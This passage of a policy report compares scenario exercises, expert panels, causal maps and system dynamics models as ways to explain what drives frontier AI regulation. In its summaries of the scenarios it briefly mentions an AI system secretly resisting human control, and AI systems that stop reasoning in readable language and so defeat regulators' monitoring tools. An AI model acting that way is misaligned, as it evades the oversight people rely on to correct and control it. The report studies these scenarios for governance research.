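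All four revisions fit what happened but lead to different predictions, so choosing between them requires evidence beyond this one case. The third has the most support, because Trump had chosen a voluntary scheme in June, before the incidents became public, and kept opposing restrictions afterwards. The first is also plausible, since the incidents did little visible damage. The second looks weakest, because rivalry does not always discourage compulsory measures. It was part of the reason the government blocked Anthropic's models in June.

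That order also shows that scenarios need more than two categories, "binding rules" and "voluntary rules," for the rules themselves. The order was compulsory, but it applied to one company and came from export law, so neither category describes American policy well.

### The British government's five scenarios

The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) updates scenarios that the office developed in 2023 to help British officials plan. More than 70 experts contributed to the 2023 set. They settled on five critical uncertainties: AI capability, access to it, safety, adoption and geopolitics. Each had two extreme states, which gave the 32 combinations mentioned above. The organisers removed the implausible or incoherent ones, leaving 13, and the experts voted for the five they considered most diverse and informative.

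The experts voted for a set of scenarios that would be useful to officials, so a plausible combination could still be left out. The office does not estimate how likely any scenario is.

Staff from 13 government bodies took part in workshops for the 2026 update, and 16 outside experts reviewed or advised on it, including Shane Legg of Google DeepMind and Francesca Rossi of IBM. The update largely kept the 2023 uncertainties but separated job losses from adoption, because people may use AI widely without losing their jobs to it. It also moved limits on computing power and data into the capability category and renamed "safety" as "security". The office rewrote all the evidence and added a more optimistic scenario, Augmented Growth, to better balance risks and opportunities.

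The table gives each scenario's scores for 2030 on a scale from 1 to 5. A higher score for job losses means more jobs lost. The scores are relative to the other scenarios, so even a capability score of 1 means AI well beyond today's.

| Scenario | Capability | Distribution and access | Security | Adoption | Job losses | Global cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
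| Open Frontier | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Augmented Growth | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Transformation Economy | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Take-Off | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 |

The five scenarios in this exercise deliberately leave out any action by the UK government so that officials can test a proposed policy against each one. British regulation is therefore treated as a response to the scenarios. International rules, however, are part of the scenarios, because the scores for global cooperation partly reflect whether countries agree on shared standards.

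The narratives still contain beliefs about what drives regulation. In Augmented Growth, dangerous incidents have led allied countries to agree on safety standards, though compliance is partial and hard to check. In Take-Off, competition between the United States and China leads people to dismiss warnings about a system that is secretly resisting human control. In Open Frontier, Western rules have little influence over the leading Chinese models.

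Across the five scenarios, the correlation between security and global cooperation is about 0.7. This is not evidence that cooperation makes AI safer, because the scenario writers chose both sets of scores. The correlation only describes their assumptions, so the scenarios should not be treated as data.

The politics in the scenarios is also odd because they leave out British policy. In Transformation Economy, unemployment reaches recession levels, large crowds protest against AI, and AI becomes the decisive political issue, yet the UK government does nothing. The Government Office for Science acknowledges that public trust could matter a great deal, particularly if it leads to significant government intervention, but treats such intervention as outside the exercise. That makes sense for testing policies, but it means the scenarios can't be used to predict whether protests on that scale would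 lead to a law.

Which uncertainties are critical also depends on who is using the scenarios. When Britain's health department adapted them, it assumed that AI would be advanced and focused on whether the health system could use it well. It kept only the three scenarios with higher capability.

### Testing European policies in five futures

*Advanced AI Possible Futures* presents five scenarios that the Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a Brussels think tank, built between August 2024 and April 2025. In Plateau, AI progress slows and openly available models spread. In Big AI, progress continues but a few companies dominate. In Arms Race, the United States and China compete. In Diplomacy, a serious incident or strong evidence of danger leads governments to cooperate. In Takeoff, AI systems automate their own research and improve very quickly.

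CFG began with 25 factors and cut them to nine yes-or-no questions. It asked, for example, whether a reliable way of aligning very capable AI exists, and whether the leading American developer is less than a year ahead of the leading Chinese one. Regulation was an input to the scenarios, since one of the questions was whether at least 20 countries and regions, including the United States, the EU and China, have made a binding agreement to restrict the most advanced or dangerous AI models.

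The nine questions give 512 combinations, and CFG explains why it discarded some of them. It ruled out an escalating state-backed AI race without automated AI research because it thought AI would probably not become a high enough national security priority. It also left out scenarios in which powerful open models are not misused on a large scale, because it thought scenarios with misuse would be more relevant to policymakers. It did not consider the omitted scenarios unlikely, so a reader who sees only the five final scenarios might wrongly conclude that powerful open models always lead to disaster.

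The factors CFG removed from its list are a better guide to its views on what drives regulation than the ones it kept. CFG wanted factors that were largely independent of each other, so it removed those that mainly worked by changing another factor on the list. These included a public backlash against AI, a widespread belief that AI is conscious, and a company crossing its own safety threshold without adequate protection, all of which CFG thought would affect the chance of an international agreement. It also removed the result of the 2024 US presidential election, which it expected to shape export controls and relations with China.

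CFG's *AI Preparedness* treats regulation as a response to its five scenarios. Evaluators assessed more than 40 policy options for Europe, judging how urgent each one was, how feasible it was politically and practically, and how well it would work across all five scenarios. They also said how confident they were in each option and chose their ten favourites. CFG kept 20 options and flagged any for which three or more evaluators saw serious risks in a particular scenario.

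Six of the 20 options came out as very urgent: unified capital markets, government pay that can attract AI experts, special zones for data centres, AI-powered cyber defence, research on protecting models against misuse, and basic safety research. The other options include simplifying EU digital regulation without losing its protections, and promoting the EU's Code of Practice as a global minimum. None of the 20 is mainly a new legal duty for frontier developers.

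CFG did not necessarily find such duties useless, because a search for options that work in every future will tend to reject a policy that fails in one of them. A licensing law, for example, might be essential in Takeoff and an expensive mistake in Plateau. CFG also says it favoured politically achievable measures. The list shows which policies look safe under uncertainty, but governments sometimes adopt policies that make sense only in one particular future.

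### One story about Europe

*Europe 2031* (Juijn, van Baarsen and colleagues, 2026), sometimes called the EU 2031 scenario, uses a single story instead. Its eight authors include AI researchers, think tank staff and investors. The journalist Tom Chivers turned their scenario into fiction. The story follows two invented characters from January 2025 to March 2031, by which time Europe has almost lost the ability to decide its own future.

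In the scenario *Europe 2031*, regulation mostly results from other events. An openly available model with strong hacking abilities sets off a wave of ransomware in 2027, and the United States and China respond by banning open frontier models. In 2028, AI systems stop reasoning in language that people can read, which breaks the tools regulators rely on. The EU's AI Office is already in proceedings against two American developers and cannot respond. A year later, the United States begins to ration frontier AI by country. The EU considers trade retaliation, but the vote falls short of the required majority.

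In that vote, a lawmaking procedure stops governments from acting on a pressure they all feel, an obstacle largely missing from the British scenarios. The paper also attributes Europe's failure mainly to its institutions, arguing that consensus and careful procedure served the EU well in calmer times but make it too slow for AI.

Europe 2031 involved no vote on critical uncertainties and no comparison of alternative combinations. According to its *About* (2026), the story was meant to "shake the continent into action", not to predict the future. Its recommendations mostly aim to gain influence through a coalition of middle powers, labour market reform, industrial robotics and huge investment in computing power.

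Someone writing a story to persuade can choose events that suit their argument. *Europe 2031: A Response, and Call for Open-Ended Inquiry*, a reply on the Effective Altruism Forum, complains that the case for building data centres in Europe depends on assumptions that the story never states openly. A commentary from the National University of Singapore (NUS) agrees that political commitment is the EU's central problem, but objects that the story adopts Silicon Valley's definition of the AI race and pays too little attention to EU members other than France and Germany.

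An apparently earlier version would have been more useful for studying drivers. Its *About* page describes a story that splits in April 2027 into two branches, The Drift and The Fight. Because the branches share a history, comparing them can at least show which decision the authors think makes the difference. That version also tracked the European Parliament's attention to AI, which researchers could measure and compare with the number and strictness of its proposals.

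### Recording disagreement among experts

In workshops, a confident or senior participant can sway the group, and people may keep unpopular views to themselves. Researchers at the RAND Corporation developed the Delphi method in the 1950s to reduce these problems. Experts answer questions separately and anonymously, see a summary of everyone's answers, and then answer again.

A standard Delphi usually looks for agreement. In 1970 Murray Turoff proposed a variant, the Policy Delphi, meant to bring out the strongest opposing views on a policy. Participants typically rate how desirable and how feasible each option is, and give their reasons. In the second round they see the arguments of people who disagreed with them and can change their ratings.

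Rating desirability and feasibility separately helps in studying regulation. Suppose two experts both want a licensing law for frontier AI, but only one rates it as feasible. They agree about the policy but disagree about the drivers, perhaps because one thinks companies would block the law. Asking only whether they support licensing would not reveal this disagreement.

Averages can also hide disagreement. If ten experts all rate a law's feasibility at 3 out of 5, the average is 3. The average is also 3 if five rate it at 1 and five at 5, even though that panel is deeply divided. A Policy Delphi should therefore report the spread of answers and the reasons behind them.

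CFG borrowed parts of the Delphi method for its scenarios. It consulted 20 experts from academia, civil society and government, and excluded people directly affiliated with industry. The experts commented on drafts in writing but also joined online discussions, so their answers were not fully independent. CFG had assumed that an AI arms race would lead to acute conflict, but some experts expected a long, tense stand-off, so CFG kept both as separate endings. This is more informative than a compromise.

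### How did the scenarios compare with events?

CFG finished its scenarios in April 2025, so we can already compare some of their assumptions about regulation with what happened. In the Diplomacy scenario, a major AI incident around the end of 2027 leads governments to negotiate safety standards and ways to verify them. The first widely noticed actual incidents came more than a year earlier, in July 2026, and Trump and Xi's agreement on AI talks followed in September.

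CFG was right that an incident could be followed by talks between rivals, but the real agreement was far weaker than the one CFG imagined. It involved two governments instead of 20 and set no limits on development. Under CFG's yes-or-no question, it counts as no agreement. Yes-or-no questions keep the number of combinations manageable, but they miss the small steps that make up most international diplomacy.

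Autumn 2026 also fits partly into two of CFG's categories, Arms Race and Diplomacy, because the United States and China were competing intensely and cooperating a little in the same month.

The British scenarios seem to have put government control over access to AI too late. In Take-Off, the US government controls who can use the most advanced AI, and its closest allies get limited access months after it does. In that scenario, AI systems outperform experts at nearly everything from 2029 onwards. The brief block on Anthropic's models in June 2026, which also covered British users, shows that a government can control access before AI is superhuman.

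The Government Office for Science published its scenarios on 15 June 2026 and described the American approach as "growth-first" and unregulated. The order against Anthropic, issued three days earlier, had called that description into question. The view was common and reasonable when the scenarios were written, and a panel would treat that kind of assumption as settled and leave it out of its list of uncertainties.

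*Europe 2031* came out in June 2026, so it is too early to judge most of it. So far, its first big incident looks different from the real ones. In the scenario, criminals misuse an openly available model, and the great powers ban such models. The incidents of July 2026 involved American companies' own models during tests, and Australia, a middle power, made the clearest promise of binding rules. The European Commission has questioned two American developers, as the scenario might suggest, but questioning falls well short of formal proceedings.

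These comparisons are a fair test of beliefs about cause and effect, but not of forecasting skill, because the scenarios were not presented as forecasts. If a scenario assumes that controls on access come only with superhuman AI, and a government imposes them earlier, the assumption was wrong, whatever probability the scenario was given.

### Who was in the room?

Scenario exercises mainly record what their participants believe about drivers. Experts can know things that no dataset contains, such as which minister is blocking a bill or what a company says in private. But they may all make the same mistake, and exercises rarely include a step that would reveal it.

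The choice of participants affects which drivers appear. CFG excluded industry, which protected its exercise from commercial influence but probably also meant that participants knew less about how companies would respond to a rule. The British exercise included experts from two AI companies. Most of its government participants came from departments that will have to deal with AI's effects, which may help explain why job losses got their own category. None of the three exercises concentrated on legislators or party strategists, who might have paid more attention to elections and votes in parliament.

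Agreement between the exercises is also weaker evidence than it looks, because they share people and ideas. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge and Hamish Hobbs contributed to both the British and the CFG scenarios. Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author of the 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, advised CFG, and *Europe 2031* thanks him and calls *AI 2027* a major inspiration. CFG also used computing projections from *AI 2027*, and regarded the British government's choice of morphological analysis as support for its own use of the method. All three exercises contain futures in which rivalry between the United States and China weakens safety efforts. Rivalry may well have that effect, but the exercises are not three independent pieces of evidence for it.

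Even a perfectly chosen panel would seldom measure how strong a driver is. The scores in a cross-impact table are experts' judgments, and nobody has observed that an incident is worth 2 and rivalry 1. Changing one score by a single point can make an impossible combination possible. In the worked example, changing the score for high rivalry from −1 to −2 brings the total for a severe incident with high rivalry to 0, so voluntary rules are no longer ruled out.

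An exercise designed to find the drivers of regulation would differ from all three. It would treat regulation as the outcome, with possible values such as "none", "voluntary", "disclosure duties" and "power to block a model". The factors would include who controls the legislature and what powers regulators already have, even where the experts feel sure of the answers. Each expert would score the links separately, and the organisers would publish all the scores, dated. Other researchers could then check the scores against later decisions and see which experts had been right about incidents and which about rivalry.

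## How do causal maps show drivers acting on one another?

The drivers of AI rules also affect each other. If an incident worries voters, for example, AI investors may spend more on elections to stop the laws those voters want. A list that scores each driver separately leaves out such links. A causal map is a diagram that shows them as arrows between factors. Each arrow means that whoever drew it thinks one factor raises or lowers the other.

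The political scientist Robert Axelrod brought causal maps into the study of politics with *Structure of Decision* (1976). He and his co-authors took causal claims from documents, such as the records of a British committee that discussed policy on Persia in 1918, and drew each claim as an arrow. The resulting maps contained almost no loops, in which an effect changes its own cause. The politicians had reasoned only from actions to consequences. Loops may matter a great deal in AI policy. For instance, a law that prevents incidents also weakens the public demand that produced it.

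No published causal map seems to show what drives frontier AI rules across several jurisdictions. Schwab and colleagues map which rules 20 jurisdictions have, but not what caused them. *Systemic Erosion in Advanced Economies* maps AI's economic risks as causal loops, and *The map is not the territory* covers one policy tool, the public registers in which cities list the algorithms they use. Two maps from 2026 cover the causes of AI regulation, but neither compares countries.

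### Arrows and loops

The simplest kind of causal map is the causal loop diagram, in which each arrow has a plus or minus sign. A plus means the two factors move in the same direction, so a rise in the cause makes the effect higher than it would otherwise have been. A minus means they move in opposite directions. Cascade Institute's *Causal Loop Diagrams Handbook Summary* (2024) says that drawing these diagrams takes no specialised knowledge but can be counterintuitive. One common mistake is to read a "positive" arrow as a good one. Barbrook-Johnson and Penn's *Systems Mapping* advises spending an extra ten minutes on the definitions at the start of a workshop, because otherwise people may misuse the arrows for hours.

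A loop with an odd number of minus signs is balancing, which means it counteracts the original change. Suppose incidents increase public worry (+), worry leads to stricter rules (+), and stricter rules reduce incidents (−). This loop has one minus sign, so it counteracts a rise in incidents. A loop with an even number of minus signs, including zero, is reinforcing, which means it amplifies the original change. Suppose investment pays for lobbying (+), lobbying weakens rules (−), and stricter rules discourage investment (−). This loop has two minus signs, so a rise in investment leads to a further rise.

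A reinforcing loop can also run in the opposite direction. If a country passes a strict law and investment falls, the industry has less money for lobbying, which makes the next strict law easier to pass.

Both loops could operate in the same country, and the signs do not show which is stronger. A diagram with both loops is therefore compatible with rules either tightening or loosening.

### Why speed outweighs safety, according to Takshashila

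In *Why AI Governance Keeps Prioritising Speed Over Safety*, Bharath Reddy uses a causal loop diagram to ask why governments keep favouring AI development when much of the public wants restraint. Reddy wrote the paper for the Takshashila Institution, an Indian think tank, which published it on 31 July 2026. The diagram has no weights and isn't based on data, and Reddy discloses that he used Anthropic's Claude to brainstorm it.

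The diagram centres on "creative insecurity", a term from Mark Taylor's book *The Politics of Innovation*. The term describes how military or economic threats from abroad lead rival groups at home to unite behind spending on science and technology. The diagram has three main loops.

| Loop | Type | How it works |
|---|---|---|
| Build Race | Reinforcing | Insecurity leads to industrial policy, which attracts investment and raises AI capability. Other states do the same, so everyone feels less secure |
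| Sinking Floor | Reinforcing | Insecure states avoid binding commitments, so international agreements are weak and lose credibility. They then offer no reassurance, and insecurity stays high |
| Lagging Brake | Balancing | Harm becomes visible, the public demands oversight, and governments regulate |

Reddy thinks the Lagging Brake works too slowly because harm takes time to surface. Lobbying also grows with investment, and capable models spread to thousands of companies, which makes it harder to decide whom to regulate. He suggests that better government monitoring or a focusing event can make the brake act sooner. His example of a focusing event is Anthropic's Mythos, whose ability to independently exploit software flaws led governments to consider checking models before release.

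The link from investment to lobbying is the most useful part of the diagram because it shows how one loop could weaken another. If Reddy is right, a country that attracts more AI investment should find it harder to regulate AI later, even if its voters become more worried.

Some of Reddy's evidence is weaker. He cites the AI summits as evidence for the Sinking Floor and writes that "the two most capable states" walked away from the 2025 summit in Paris, but the two governments that refused to sign the Paris declaration were the United States and Britain, and China signed it. His starting claim, that every major power chose innovation over safety, also fits the EU poorly, since its legislators delayed the rules for high-risk systems but kept those for general-purpose models.

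The diagram also lacks an arrow from insecurity to compulsory controls. The US government blocked Anthropic's models in June because it feared what foreigners might do with them, so insecurity can produce restrictions as well as investment. Adding that arrow would make the diagram more accurate but its predictions less clear, because insecurity could then lead to either stricter or looser rules. Because the same loops apply to every state, the diagram doesn't explain why South Korea has a binding law and Japan doesn't.

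### Putting weights on the arrows

A fuzzy cognitive map gives each arrow a weight, usually between −1 and 1, so that strong influences count for more than weak ones. The engineer Bart Kosko introduced these maps in 1986, building on Axelrod's work. *Causal Modeling with Feedback Fuzzy Cognitive Maps* (Osoba and Kosko, 2019) describes how a user can set the causes and policy options and then work forward to their effects.

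Each factor has a value, and its next value depends on the current values of its causes:

next value = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ)

Here x₁ to xₙ are the values of the causes and w₁ to wₙ are the weights on their arrows. The function f keeps the result within a fixed range. A common choice is the hyperbolic tangent, which turns any number into one between −1 and 1 and preserves its sign.

Suppose two countries face the same incidents (0.8), the same rivalry with other states (0.6) and the same pressure from industry (0.5). A positive outcome means a country's AI rules become stricter, and a negative one means they become looser. All the weights are invented for illustration.

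| Driver | Level in both countries | Weight in A | Contribution in A | Weight in B | Contribution in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incidents | 0.8 | +0.7 | +0.56 | +0.4 | +0.32 |
| Rivalry | 0.6 | −0.2 | −0.12 | −0.5 | −0.30 |
| Industry pressure | 0.5 | −0.2 | −0.10 | −0.4 | −0.20 |
| Total | | | +0.34 | | −0.18 |

The hyperbolic tangent turns these totals into about +0.33 and −0.18. Country A tightens its rules and country B loosens them, although every driver is at the same level in both.

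With rivalry and industry pressure held constant, A tightens its rules whenever incidents exceed about 0.31 (0.22 divided by 0.7). B would need incidents above 1.25, which is impossible because the maximum is 1. But if rivalry fell from 0.6 to 0.2, B's total would rise to +0.02, and its existing incidents would be just enough for it to tighten its rules.

In this example, the weights represent filters, such as a president's veto or a regulator's existing powers. A country where one politician can block every bill might have a low weight on incidents. The map shows that the weight is low, but explaining why requires studying the country's institutions.

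### What happens after many steps

Repeating the calculation lets effects travel around the loops. In a tiny map, for example, incidents and rules might each be on or off. Incidents are on unless rules were on in the previous step, and rules are on only if incidents were on in that step.

| Step | Incidents | Rules |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | On | Off |
| 2 | On | On |
| 3 | Off | On |
| 4 | Off | Off |
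| 5 | On | Off |

Step 5 is the same as step 1, so the pattern repeats forever, which is called a limit cycle. Other maps settle on values that no longer change, called a fixed point. *Fuzzy Cognitive Maps and Neutrosophic Cognitive Maps* treats either result as a summary of how all the influences work together.

The cycle comes from assuming that governments repeal a safety law as soon as accidents stop, which they rarely do. This could be fixed by adding an arrow from rules to themselves, meaning that a law tends to stay in force. Running a map can therefore expose a mistake that is hard to see in the drawing.

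A step in such a map has no fixed duration. Five steps could take five weeks or five years, so the map might show that an incident leads to a law but not how long that takes. *Systems Theoretic Techniques for Modeling, Control, and Decision Support* (2010) listed physical time and the reliability of predictions among the subjects that still needed work.

### Where the arrows come from

Researchers can draw a causal map from documents, as Axelrod did, or by asking people what causes what. Many do both. *Artificial intelligence and the transformation of higher education institutions* (2024) presents a causal loop diagram that researchers built from published work and their own knowledge, then asked experts in the field to check.

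In interviews, people usually list the factors they consider important and draw arrows between them. *Fuzzy Cognitive Maps Of Local People Impacted By Dam Construction* explains that interviewees can describe each arrow's strength in words such as "a little", "somewhat" or "a lot". A researcher might convert these into 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75. The conversion is arbitrary, and two people may use different words for the same strength.

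Participatory systems mapping, a workshop method developed by Barbrook-Johnson and Penn, produces larger maps, usually with at least 20 factors and often 50 or 100, and several times as many arrows. A group starts with the outcome it cares about, suggests factors that influence it and connects them. The group adds policies last, because people otherwise tend to fall back on familiar accounts in which a policy leads straight to its intended result.

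No single group knows everything that matters, so researchers sometimes merge several maps. Spekkink (2025) describes six workshops on the ecological quality of ditches, with participants including farmers, banks, nature organisations and policymakers. The results went into one map. A similar study of AI rules could hold separate workshops with legislators' staff, regulators, company lobbyists and campaigners in Brussels, Sacramento and Seoul.

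Averaging can hide disagreement in causal maps, as it does in expert panels. If a lobbyist gives the arrow from industry pressure to good rules a weight of +0.6, because companies understand the technology, and a campaigner gives it −0.4, the average is a misleading +0.1. i2Insights' *Seven methods for mapping systems* notes that people often make several versions of a fuzzy cognitive map to capture different views. For a subject as contested as AI regulation, keeping the versions separate seems better than averaging them.

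A causal map comparing countries would need a separate outcome for each of the five ways in which rules can differ, rather than a single factor called "strictness". Industry pressure, for instance, might weaken enforcement without changing which models a law covers. Schwab and colleagues found that the 20 jurisdictions they studied differ in the form of their rules and do not fall on a single scale from weak to strong. A quarter of the legal and policy instruments in their sample cover only one sector, such as finance or the courts.

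### Finding the central factors

Once a map is finished, researchers often look for the factors that matter most. The simplest measure is a factor's degree, the number of arrows going into and out of it. In a weighted map, researchers can add up the weights instead, ignoring their signs. Another measure, betweenness, counts how often a factor lies on the shortest route between two others. A factor with high betweenness may be a bottleneck, such as a committee that every bill has to pass through.

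These measures depend heavily on how finely the mapmaker divides the subject. For example, splitting "industry pressure" into lobbying, campaign donations and threats to leave the country could turn one arrow to AI rules into three, even though industry's actual influence is the same. A well-studied driver may look central simply because people can think of more ways to subdivide it.

A factor with few arrows can also be decisive. President Trump's veto would rank low in a map of US federal policy because it might have only one arrow, to whether bills become law.

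It is safer to use centrality to choose which parts of a map to examine more closely. Barbrook-Johnson and Penn extract smaller maps from the full one, for example everything within two steps of a chosen factor, and discuss them with the people who made the full map. They also ask which factors could easily change and who controls them. An influential factor may be a vulnerability if it could easily change or if someone outside the system controls it. If people inside the system can control it, it may be a good place to intervene.

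### Adding time: stocks, flows and delays

System dynamics, which Jay Forrester developed at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in the 1950s, adds time to the map. Its basic parts are stocks, which are amounts that build up or run down, and flows, which change them. The number of AI laws in force is a stock. New laws flow in and repeals flow out. Over a short period,

new stock = old stock + (inflow − outflow) × length of period.

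The modeller can also add delays, such as the months between an incident and a vote. A computer then repeatedly recalculates all the stocks to show how they change.

WillPetillo, lwen2027 and two colleagues applied this method to AI governance in *Systems Dynamics Model for Pausing AI*. They built the model at the 2026 AI Safety Camp, a research programme for people interested in AI safety, and posted it on 18 June, before the Hugging Face attack.

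The model has three layers. "Reality" contains the technical and market forces behind AI development. "Perception" covers present and future harms. "Response" covers politics, where public concern, activism and industry influence shape domestic and international regulation. Regulation then feeds back into "Reality" by limiting the growth of AI capability.

| Loop | What happens in it |
|---|---|
| Capability | Each advance brings better tools and more investment, which speed up the next advance |
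| Safety research | Better AI helps researchers learn to control AI, but also creates more powerful systems to control |
| Public grievance | Growing capability causes harm and raises the risk of losing control. The public becomes angry, and regulation then limits capability |
| Regulatory capture | Fast development makes the economy dependent on AI, which funds lobbying against a pause and allows development to continue |

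In the model, activists speed up the conversion of harm into regulation, and vested interests obstruct it. Users can adjust these and other settings to match their own beliefs.

The team began by writing short causal stories in plain English. One group searched the literature for evidence for and against the stories, while another turned the most important ones into diagrams. They then converted the diagrams into equations. Most variables run from 0 to 1. A capability of 1 means full artificial general intelligence, where the team expects many of the model's assumptions to fail.

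Their main conclusion is that the path from a new AI capability to regulation has many steps, and that some pressure is lost and delayed at each. If there are five steps and each passes on 70% of the pressure it receives, only about 17% reaches the end. If the public overreacts to an incident and one step passes on 150%, the figure rises to 36%. The team therefore thinks transparency laws may matter more than they appear to, if they help governments respond faster to later incidents.

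### When does regulation catch up?

WillPetillo and colleagues also built a much smaller model of a growing "capacity" and a "limiter" that responds to the gap between them. They found that what matters is how quickly the gap produces more of the limiter, compared with how quickly capacity accelerates. A simple pair of equations reproduces the pattern. Let C be AI capability, L the strength of regulation and G = C − L the gap. Then

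dC/dt = aG and dL/dt = kG.

Here a is the rate at which the gap lets capability grow, and k is the rate at which it strengthens regulation. Subtracting one equation from the other gives dG/dt = (a − k)G, so the gap grows exponentially when k is smaller than a and shrinks when k is larger. The table shows an invented case in which capability starts at 1, regulation starts at 0, and a is 0.5 per year.

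| Speed of regulation, k | Capability after ten years | Long-run pattern |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 23.4 | Exponential growth |
| 0.5 | 6.0 | Growth in a straight line |
| 1 | 2.0 | Levels off at 2 |

Starting regulation earlier affects how high capability gets, but only a higher k can stop it from growing indefinitely. If this is roughly right, a government that passes one law early and never updates it will fall behind a government that starts late but keeps responding.

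Adding a delay makes the condition stricter. In the last row, regulation responds to the gap as it was some time ago. If that delay exceeds about 1.2 years, capability swings up and down by growing amounts instead of leveling off. Such swings would be unrealistic, since developers do not forget how to build their models, but the result shows that even a strong response can fail to stabilize capability if it comes too late.

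All of this depends on regulation that limits capability, and most existing rules do not limit it. California's SB 53, for example, lets developers train models as powerful as they like. Even many such laws might leave L at zero in these equations.

### How much do the simulations show?

WillPetillo and colleagues see the main benefit of modeling as making their beliefs explicit, and they use the simulations mostly to check consistency. When a result looked implausible, they reconsidered the logic behind it. This is a sensible way to find errors, but it means that the model's agreement with their expectations is not evidence for those expectations. They have not yet done a sensitivity analysis, which would vary the model's settings to see which conclusions still hold.

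People often object that such models make vague ideas look precise. The team answers that choosing a number forces people to notice what they don't know, and that their own list of unknowns grew as they worked. That is a good defence of building a model, but readers who see only the finished curve benefit less.

The model represents incidents as a smooth "incident rate", an acknowledged simplification, since real incidents are sudden and irregular. A rate treats one accident with a hundred victims much like a hundred accidents with one victim each, but the single large accident would almost certainly attract more political attention.

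Events since June have also tested the team's argument that voluntary commitments make binding rules seem less necessary. The White House Accord of September 2026 was such a commitment, but in November House members introduced a bill for compulsory government reviews, and senators continued to press for stronger standards. The Accord may have reduced support for binding rules, but it did not end the effort to pass them.

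### Many maps fit the same history

The invented country B shows why it is hard to work out weights from past decisions. Its total of −0.18 came from weights of +0.4 on incidents, −0.5 on rivalry and −0.4 on industry pressure, but weights of +0.15, −0.5 and 0 give the same total. Someone who had observed only B's decision could not tell whether industry pressure mattered. With the first set of weights, removing all industry pressure would raise the total to +0.02 and B would start to tighten its rules, while with the second it would change nothing.

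More decisions would help, but a map needs a lot of them. Ten factors have 90 possible arrows between them, and only a handful of jurisdictions have binding rules on frontier models. *A Review on Fuzzy Cognitive Mapping* (2026) classes fuzzy cognitive maps as a type of neural network, which helps explain why computers can estimate their weights from data. With so few laws, though, many sets of weights would fit equally well. It would also be unsafe to apply weights from one set of countries to the rest of the world. Prabhakar and colleagues, for example, chose their eight jurisdictions to cover different forms of governance and warn that these are not a representative sample.

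Weights may also change, for example when an election replaces a government that ignores incidents with one that responds to them. Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025), in *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance*, argue that a small change in a complex system can have very different overall effects, depending on how the parts interact. A weight estimated from minor breaches may therefore be a poor guide to what would follow a disaster.

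Leaving a factor out of a causal map can create a false arrow. More capable models attract investment and can also cause more serious incidents, so investment and incidents can rise together. If the map omits capability, someone may draw an arrow between them.

### What would test an arrow?

An arrow in a causal map is a claim about what would happen if someone changed the cause and left everything else alone. *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* (2025) recommends structural causal models for AI governance because they make such claims explicit. Each factor in these models has an equation relating it to its causes, and the researcher can replace one equation with a fixed value to see how the other factors change. When factors affect each other in a loop, the map needs dates to show the order. For example, incidents in July affect rules in September, which affect incidents the following year.

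Researchers cannot run an experiment that sets the number of AI incidents in a country, so they have to look for situations that resemble such an experiment. The analysis of news and search data from 2015 to 2025 was an attempted test of the arrow from public attention to regulation, but it produced no clear result, and testing other arrows requires different data.

| Arrow | Useful data | What would count against it |
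|---|---|---|
| Incidents lead to stricter rules | Drafts from before and after an incident became public, in affected and unaffected countries | Drafts tighten equally in both groups |
| Lobbying weakens rules | Dated company letters, meeting records and amendments | The changes companies wanted were already in the draft before they asked |
| Election spending changes votes | Votes by members who narrowly won with AI money, compared with members who narrowly beat AI-backed candidates | The two groups vote alike on AI |
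| Rivalry weakens rules | Cabinet papers and drafts from before and after a sudden change in relations with a rival | Drafts do not change, and officials give other reasons |
| Strict rules reduce incidents | Incident counts from a source that the rules do not affect | Incidents fall just as much where rules stay the same |

None of these tests is conclusive. Affected and unaffected countries may have differed before the incident, and there were few close races with AI money in 2026. Lobbyists may persuade an official before any letter is written. But each test could give the mapmaker a reason to remove an arrow, which a workshop vote seldom does.

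The arrow from rules back to incidents is probably the hardest to test. *Exploring Known Unknowns in the AI Regulatory Landscape* points out that it is difficult to measure how regulation changes behaviour and how that behaviour changes outcomes. Reporting laws complicate this further because they change the share of incidents that are recorded. Suppose companies disclose 20 of a country's 100 incidents a year. A new law cuts the total to 60 and forces companies to disclose 80% of them, or 48. Recorded incidents have more than doubled although the law worked, and a mapmaker who relied on the official count would give the arrow the wrong sign.

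## Do shared drivers explain why countries diverge?

A driver that is equally strong everywhere, and has the same effect everywhere, cannot explain why countries' rules differ. Suppose the strictness of a country's rules, s, is

s = b + wd

where d is the strength of a driver, w is its weight (how much one unit of the driver changes the rules) and b is everything else. The difference between countries A and B is then

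s(A) − s(B) = [b(A) − b(B)] + [w(A)d(A) − w(B)d(B)].

If both countries have the same d and the same w, the second bracket is zero. Say b is 6 in A and 2 in B, and w is 0.5 in both. When d rises from 2 to 6, A's rules go from 7 to 9 and B's from 3 to 5. The rise in d explains why both countries tightened their rules, but the gap between them stays at 4.

Something similar may have happened in the opposite direction in early 2026. AI Central's *Becoming Ungovernable*, a March commentary, argues that the United States, the EU and Britain had all retreated from regulating AI, although they started from very different positions. A shared fear of losing investment could explain why all three moved the same way, but not why the EU had a comprehensive AI law to weaken and the United States did not. The three retreats are weak evidence even of a common direction, because they concerned partly different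 subjects, with Britain's being about copyright.

### Four ways a shared driver can still matter

Under the equation, shared drivers can cause divergence if their strength or weight differs between countries. Countries can also diverge because the same driver arrives at different points in their political calendars or acts through different institutions.

Strength is the easiest of these to measure. Private investment in AI in 2024 was $109.1 billion in the United States and $4.5 billion in Britain, according to figures that Prabhakar and colleagues cite. The American economy is about eight times the size of Britain's, so American investment was roughly three times as large relative to GDP. If the fear of losing investment affected regulation only through the amount at stake, Britain should have found it easier than the United States to adopt binding rules, but neither country has them at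 national level.

Public support for regulation also varies. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports survey results in which support differed between countries even after adjustment for people's age, education, income and occupation. Countries seem to differ more in how strongly their citizens support regulation than in whether they support it. Helberger, Morosoli and colleagues (2025), in *Governments Want to Ease AI Regulation for Innovation, But Do Citizens Agree?*, report that citizens in six countries did not favour deregulation. Public opinion can explain regulatory differences among those six only if it is stronger, or has more influence on policy, in some of them than in others.

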